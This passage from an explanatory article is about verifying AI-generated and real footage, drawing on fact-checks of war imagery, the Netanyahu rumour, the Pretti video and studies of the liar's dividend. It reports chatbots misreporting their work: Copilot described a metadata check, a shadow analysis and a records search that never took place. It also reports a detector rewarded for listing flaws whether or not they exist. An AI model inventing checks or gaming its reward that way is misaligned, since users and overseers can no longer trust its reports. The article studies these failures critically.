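Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Google objected that the models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. But the fact checks were online by then. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had supplied links to posts instead of the media files, and had not used the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

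Chatbots did better with written propaganda in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). AI summaries above search results did worse. The contrast with Sora videos makes sense, since a written claim can be searched for directly.

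### Reasons that don't support the verdict

A detailed explanation can make a verdict look better founded than it is. In one of Li's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a real cooking video fake because the food had supposedly vanished from a bowl as a woman tipped it toward a blender. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot misidentified a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar as Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Its answer described a metadata check, a shadow analysis and a search of copyright records that never took place.

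Training can encourage a detector to report flaws that aren't in the clip. Skyra, for example, is rewarded for the number and format of the flaws it lists, whether or not they are there. Li and colleagues warn that its explanations may be overconfident or partly hallucinated. They also found that a version trained to answer without reasoning was right only 54% of the time. The reasoning therefore helps, but this doesn't show that the flaw Skyra names determined its verdict. A direct test would be to repair that flaw in the clip and see whether the verdict changes.

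A related problem is that a system rewarded only for correct verdicts may reach them through irrelevant checks. Du and colleagues therefore added a reward for calling the inspectors that matched the known flaws.

### Hoax pages and recent events

Searching introduces errors when the results repeat the hoax. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added a claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, citing fake news articles. The risk is greatest when a query restates the false claim, because the best-matching pages may be copies of the hoax.

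Human fact-checkers reduce this risk by prioritizing official records, data and firsthand statements. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026) note in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* that automated systems usually treat all retrieved documents as interchangeable text. AgentFact's source ratings are a sensible remedy, although a convincing imitation of a news site could still get a good rating.

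For very recent events, there may be no reliable page for a chatbot to find. It can then accept a fake, or wrongly treat the lack of coverage as proof that genuine material is fake. GPT-5 called a genuine Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated because its search had failed to find a copy at a reputable outlet. It argued, reasonably, that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press.

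Tests based on old hoaxes can hide this weakness, since the answers may be in a model's training data or easy to find online. Xu and colleagues filter their web searches to exclude the answers. *VeriTaS* (2026) instead keeps adding recent claims with images and videos, so that later models are tested on claims that could not have been in their training data.

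## Plausible fakes and real footage that looks fake

A fake video can pass a check for news coverage if it depicts an event that really happened. On October 25, 2026, hundreds of people marched against immigration in Gosport, a town on England's south coast. Two weeks later, the Facebook account UK Today posted a video of a crowd there chanting "Deport" under British flags. An AI model had made it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated* (2026).

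The scene was plausible, and anyone who looked up the protest would have found it on a local news site. The useful evidence was in the post itself, whose caption ended with a notice that AI had made the reel and that it didn't show a verified protest. Hive Moderation and Google's SynthID detector both classified the video as AI-generated. There were more claps than people clapping, a phone vanished from a protester's hand, and a shop had one sign reading "Tesco" and another reading "Teso". If someone had reposted a cleaner version without the notice or the watermark, a checker would have had to compare it with pictures of the real march.

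Everyday scenes are just as hard to fault. Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026) concerns a clip of people in a block of flats hanging out England flags after someone tells a neighbor to remove his. Residents could easily do this without any newspaper reporting it. Full Fact relied on wrongly drawn St George's crosses and audio glitches. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Claiming To Show Nepal Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026) concerns a generated video of a village street in Nepal, which an X account posted on the day of the August floods. Lead Stories relied on visible glitches and a detector's score of 97.2%. Context contributed little to any of these verdicts.

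### A clearer view of a real accident

In November 2026 a TikTok video showed a woman stumbling off a treadmill and falling backward out of an open window. The accident really happened, although it sounds like something a model would invent. A security camera recorded it in Pontianak, Indonesia, on June 18, 2024. Lead Stories' *FAKE 2026 Video Based On 2024 Indonesian Incident* (2026) found that the TikTok video was an AI-generated version of that recording. The fake shows the fall clearly and from an angle that no camera captured, whereas the original is blurry and partly obstructed.

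The fall takes up five seconds of a 77-second video. The rest has a narrator with a British accent and scenes of courtrooms, police cars and press briefings. The narrator calls the woman Sienna, which was not her name, and according to the caption, the gym had to pay £500,000. Indonesian courts reported a settlement of 225 million rupiah, about £9,400, and a suspended one-year sentence for the gym's owner.

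Hive, SynthID and another commercial detector, Sightengine, found no sign of AI in the clip. Lead Stories identified it as a fake by comparing it with the original recording. But a checker who found the original could still have mistaken the new clip for a sharper copy or a second camera's view. Reposting can blur, crop or mirror a recording, and one copy of the fake was mirrored. But reposting doesn't move a support column or change who is on the next treadmill, so a checker needs to compare details like these. The date was another reason for doubt. Lead Stories found no copy of the clear version from before mid-November 2026, and a genuine recording of a much-discussed death would probably not have stayed hidden for more than two years.

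### A radar base in the wrong country

Early in the Iran war, the *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. According to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), the images showed a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth view from February 10, 2025, and somebody had used AI to add damage to the "after" picture.

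*Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) describes a good contextual clue: a row of cars stood in identical positions in a Google Earth view of a base and in a picture that supposedly showed the base after an attack more than a year later. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) adds that the supposed post-attack picture contained a SynthID watermark and buildings missing from the Google Earth view.

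Checking the news would not have exposed this fake, because most of the story around it was true. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, though it differed from the damage in the fake. Iran also seems to have hit the radar in Qatar. Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026) report in *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* that a satellite image from March 3 showed debris at one face of the radar and water left by firefighters.

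On the same day, Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*, examined a different fake, which supposedly showed the radar from the ground. The picture showed one octagonal antenna array, but the real building has three circular ones. Thompson noted that neither officials nor new satellite images had confirmed Iran's claim of a strike, but sensibly judged only the picture. A checker who took the lack of confirmation as proof that no strike had happened would soon have been proved wrong. In April, ground photographs suggested even more damage than the satellite images had, according to The Aviationist (2026).

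Some of the delay was deliberate. Beaule and colleagues note that Planet Labs held back new images of the region for 14 days, and that another supplier, Vantor, does not share images of US military sites. During such a gap, a forger can offer the first picture of damage that people already expect to see.

### Cheap and costly context

The treadmill video came with a name, a court case and a sum of money, details that took its maker almost no effort to add. Impersonating a reputable source is also easy. DW describes an X account that used the stolen logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite image company, to post fake pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat.

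The cost of faking a piece of context depends largely on who controls it:

| Context | Who controls it | What it is worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caption, names, narration | Whoever posts the clip | Almost nothing, except as a list of claims to check |
| Account name and logo | The account's owner | Little, unless the organization confirms the account elsewhere |
| A second angle | Whoever posts it | Little, unless it comes from an independent source |
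| A named witness | A person whom others can question | A good deal, especially if several witnesses have no connection |
| A court or company record | An institution with its own archive | Strong for the event, weaker for the clip |
| Later consequences, such as a trial or repairs | Many people, over months | Strong for the event, but late |

Context that is hard to fake mostly supports the claim that an event happened, so it is limited evidence that a clip of the event is real. Suppose that 80 of 100 clips are real, 12 are generated clips of invented events and 8 are generated clips of real events. A search confirms the event for 72 of the real clips (90%), all 8 generated clips of real events and none of the clips of invented events. Of the 80 clips with a confirmed event, 8 are generated, so confirmation lowers the chance that a clip is fake from 20% to 10%. If forgers switch entirely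 to real events, 92 clips will have a confirmed event and 20 of them will be generated. The chance that a confirmed clip is fake is then about 22%, so confirming the event no longer helps.

A record helps more when it mentions something visible or audible in the clip. The court announcements from Pontianak confirmed that a woman had died but contradicted the claim about the payout.

### Events too small to leave a record

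Many clips show events that nobody would write down. A quarrel over flags in a block of flats may leave only a letter from the landlord and a few neighbors' memories. The supposed bull shark at a private dock in Florida would have left even less. Lead Stories relied on AI labels and detectors to check that clip, and one detector gave a score of 85.4%. For events like these, failing to find a record should hardly change a checker's estimate of whether the clip is real.

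A reporter can still ask the neighbors or request the original file, but only if the clip identifies the place, and the treadmill video didn't mention Indonesia. A fatal accident nearly always leaves official records, but somebody searching in English for a woman called Sienna probably wouldn't have found them. A forger can make existing records hard to find by changing a name and leaving out the country.

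### Netanyahu's hands

Checking for oddities also leads people to reject real footage, because the real clips that spread mostly show unlikely things. Members of r/RealOrAI wrongly flagged a third of the real posts they judged. In the second week of the Iran war, a similar mistake fed a rumor that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026).

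Several of the supposed clues were about context. Netanyahu had missed a meeting, two US envoys had cancelled a visit to Israel, and the US Treasury secretary had been called out of a television interview to see the president. Believers combined these events into one story, although each could easily have had its own explanation. When Netanyahu gave a press briefing on March 12, people looking at a still from the video mistook the bulge of his palm for a sixth finger and concluded that AI had generated the video.

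On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands. Viewers objected that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. In another video the next day, a ring seemed to vanish from his finger. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) attributes most of these oddities to video compression and a cut between shots. *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (Thompson, 2026) explains that a jacket sleeve slides up when its wearer reaches forward. Grok told users that the briefing was AI-generated, citing the six fingers, and later called the café video a deepfake.

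Fact-checkers had several kinds of evidence that the café video was real:

- The café posted its own pictures of the visit.
- Beams and shelves in the video matched a recording that designers had made there in September 2025.
- The date on the screen was in 2026.
- Three expert teams, whom the human rights organization WITNESS had asked to analyze the video, found it very likely authentic.
- On March 17 Netanyahu appeared in a video with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee.

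The matching interior is the weakest evidence, because a forger could have started from a picture of the café. The café's pictures and the ambassador's appearance are much stronger, since a forger would have needed the café and the US embassy to take part or keep quiet. Software alone would have left more doubt, because a deepfake detection company found no signs of AI but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

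Chowdhury concludes that people believed Netanyahu less as he produced more evidence. The article shows that many skeptics raised a new objection whenever fact-checkers answered the last one, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

### The Pretti video

Politics played a larger part in the second case. On January 24, 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot dead Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Four days later The News Movement, a media company, published a video its crew had filmed on January 13. In it, Pretti shouts at federal agents and kicks out a taillight on their car, and the agents pull him to the ground. Supporters of the administration used the video to portray him as violent.

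Some people who were angry about his death replied that the video was AI. The Present Age's *“That’s AI” (It Isn’t)* (2026) quotes many of them, including one who would accept nothing less than testimony under oath, but it doesn't measure how common such replies were. Few of the people quoted pointed to anything wrong with the picture, and several instead mentioned who had shared the video or whom it helped. Other people shared an AI-enhanced still of the shooting as evidence, although the software had left one agent without a head.

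The BBC found that the man in the video had the same coat, facial hair and gait as Pretti, and a face recognition tool suggested a 97% match, according to Mediaite's *BBC Confirms Authenticity of Viral Video Appearing to Show Alex Pretti*. These checks are good evidence of who the video depicts, but a competent deepfake of Pretti would also resemble him, so they are weak evidence that a camera recorded it.

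Other people's accounts were more convincing. A lawyer who witnessed the confrontation had filmed it separately. Snopes' *Real videos show confrontation between Alex Pretti and federal officers* reports that Pretti's family and their lawyer confirmed the footage was real. The family had no reason to vouch for a damaging fake. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) cites a person with knowledge of the incident who said Pretti had told his family about the confrontation.

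The Department of Homeland Security reportedly said it had no record of the confrontation. Someone who relied heavily on official records would have counted this against the video, even though two people had filmed the event and a crowd had watched it.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage guilty people gain when they can plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump said that if something really bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI". Months later he called genuine archive footage of Ronald Reagan "probably AI".

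In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 US adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people read about it and others watched it on video. The politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

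| False claim | Scandal in text, 2021 | Scandal in text, 2022 | Scandal on video, 2021 | Scandal on video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant gain | +0.14 |

The figures are gains in support, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing, and are fairly large for a single short statement. In the 2021 text group, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32 to 34% opposed one who claimed misinformation.

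Falsely calling a story fake also worked better than apologizing. It was at least as effective as a plain denial but not clearly better, so much of the benefit may come from simply denying the story. The false claims had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal and generally did not affect their trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues also found that fact-checking can eliminate the benefit.

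The weak results for video are reassuring but old. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the claims failed because people thought video was hard to fake. The last experiments took place in November 2022, before the public could make convincing clips by typing a sentence. The one significant gain against video also came in 2022, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% the year before. The researchers give growing awareness and the midterm elections that had just taken place as possible reasons for the gain.

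Falsely claiming that a real recording is AI-generated can also fail to convince people. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic leaked recording of himself and two other men as AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement. Only 1.9% believed him and 91.4% did not. Many commenters thought AI could not produce the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local jargon, which was a better argument in 2023 than it is now. Others pointed to his reputation.

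Mohamed also examined reactions to a tweet with an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief. Most commenters distrusted it, most often because of who had posted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons they gave referred to AI. Many of the same people might have believed the recording if a more popular source had posted it.

### Doubt after watching AI videos

People may also become more suspicious without any encouragement. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One group first watched clearly labeled AI-generated videos, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched only videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgments and a weaker sense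 of social connection.

Every video in the second part was made by people, so all of the extra doubt was misplaced, and the study can't show whether the same doubt would have helped viewers catch fakes. The study was also small and measured only how people felt shortly after watching, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. But it suggests that labeling AI videos, which many platforms now do, does not fully protect trust in the real videos shown alongside them.

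Poor picture quality can add to the doubt, as Wegmann and colleagues found with their distorted educational video. People who witness wars often have to film from far away and send their clips through apps that compress them, so some of the most important real footage is the easiest to doubt.

### What each error costs

How suspicious a person should be depends on what they would lose by being wrong. Let p be the probability that a clip is generated, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the clip as real costs pM on average, and treating it as generated costs (1 − p)F. It is therefore better to treat the clip as generated when

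p > F / (F + M)

A viewer who mistakes a real clip for a fake does little harm by not sharing it. If sharing a fake is nine times as bad as withholding a real clip, the viewer should not share a clip whenever the chance that it is fake is above 10%. But someone who also disbelieves every clip above that level will reject a lot of real footage. In Dale's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, Hany Farid advises people to get their news from credible outlets during a war instead of from random accounts. This avoids much of the problem because viewers then have fewer clips to judge for themselves.

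A newsroom has to decide separately whether to broadcast a clip and whether to call it fake. Broadcasting a fake can damage its reputation for years, while waiting may delay the story by only a few hours. If broadcasting a fake is 19 times as bad as delaying a real clip, the newsroom should not broadcast a clip with more than a 5% chance of being generated. Wrongly calling a clip fake can discredit an honest witness and help whoever the footage incriminates. If that is 19 times as bad as failing to expose a fake, the newsroom should be at least 95% sure before it calls a clip fake. When the chance is between 5% and 95%, it should say that it hasn't verified the clip.

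In a criminal court, the balance between missed fakes and false alarms depends on which side offers the video. If prosecutors show a video of the defendant committing a crime, missing a fake could convict an innocent person. Wrongly flagging a real video could do the same when the defendant offers it as an alibi. Unlike viewers, courts can usually question whoever filmed a clip and ask for the original file, though this helps less when the witness has died or fled.

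Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that AI gives those responsible for abuses an instant alibi that requires no evidence. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates such claims, thinks the standard of proof should depend on the source, and that calling a government's official video fake should require far more evidence than calling a random TikTok clip fake. Human rights groups working with WITNESS have begun to verify real footage of conflicts before anyone disputes it, because they expect someone to call it AI.
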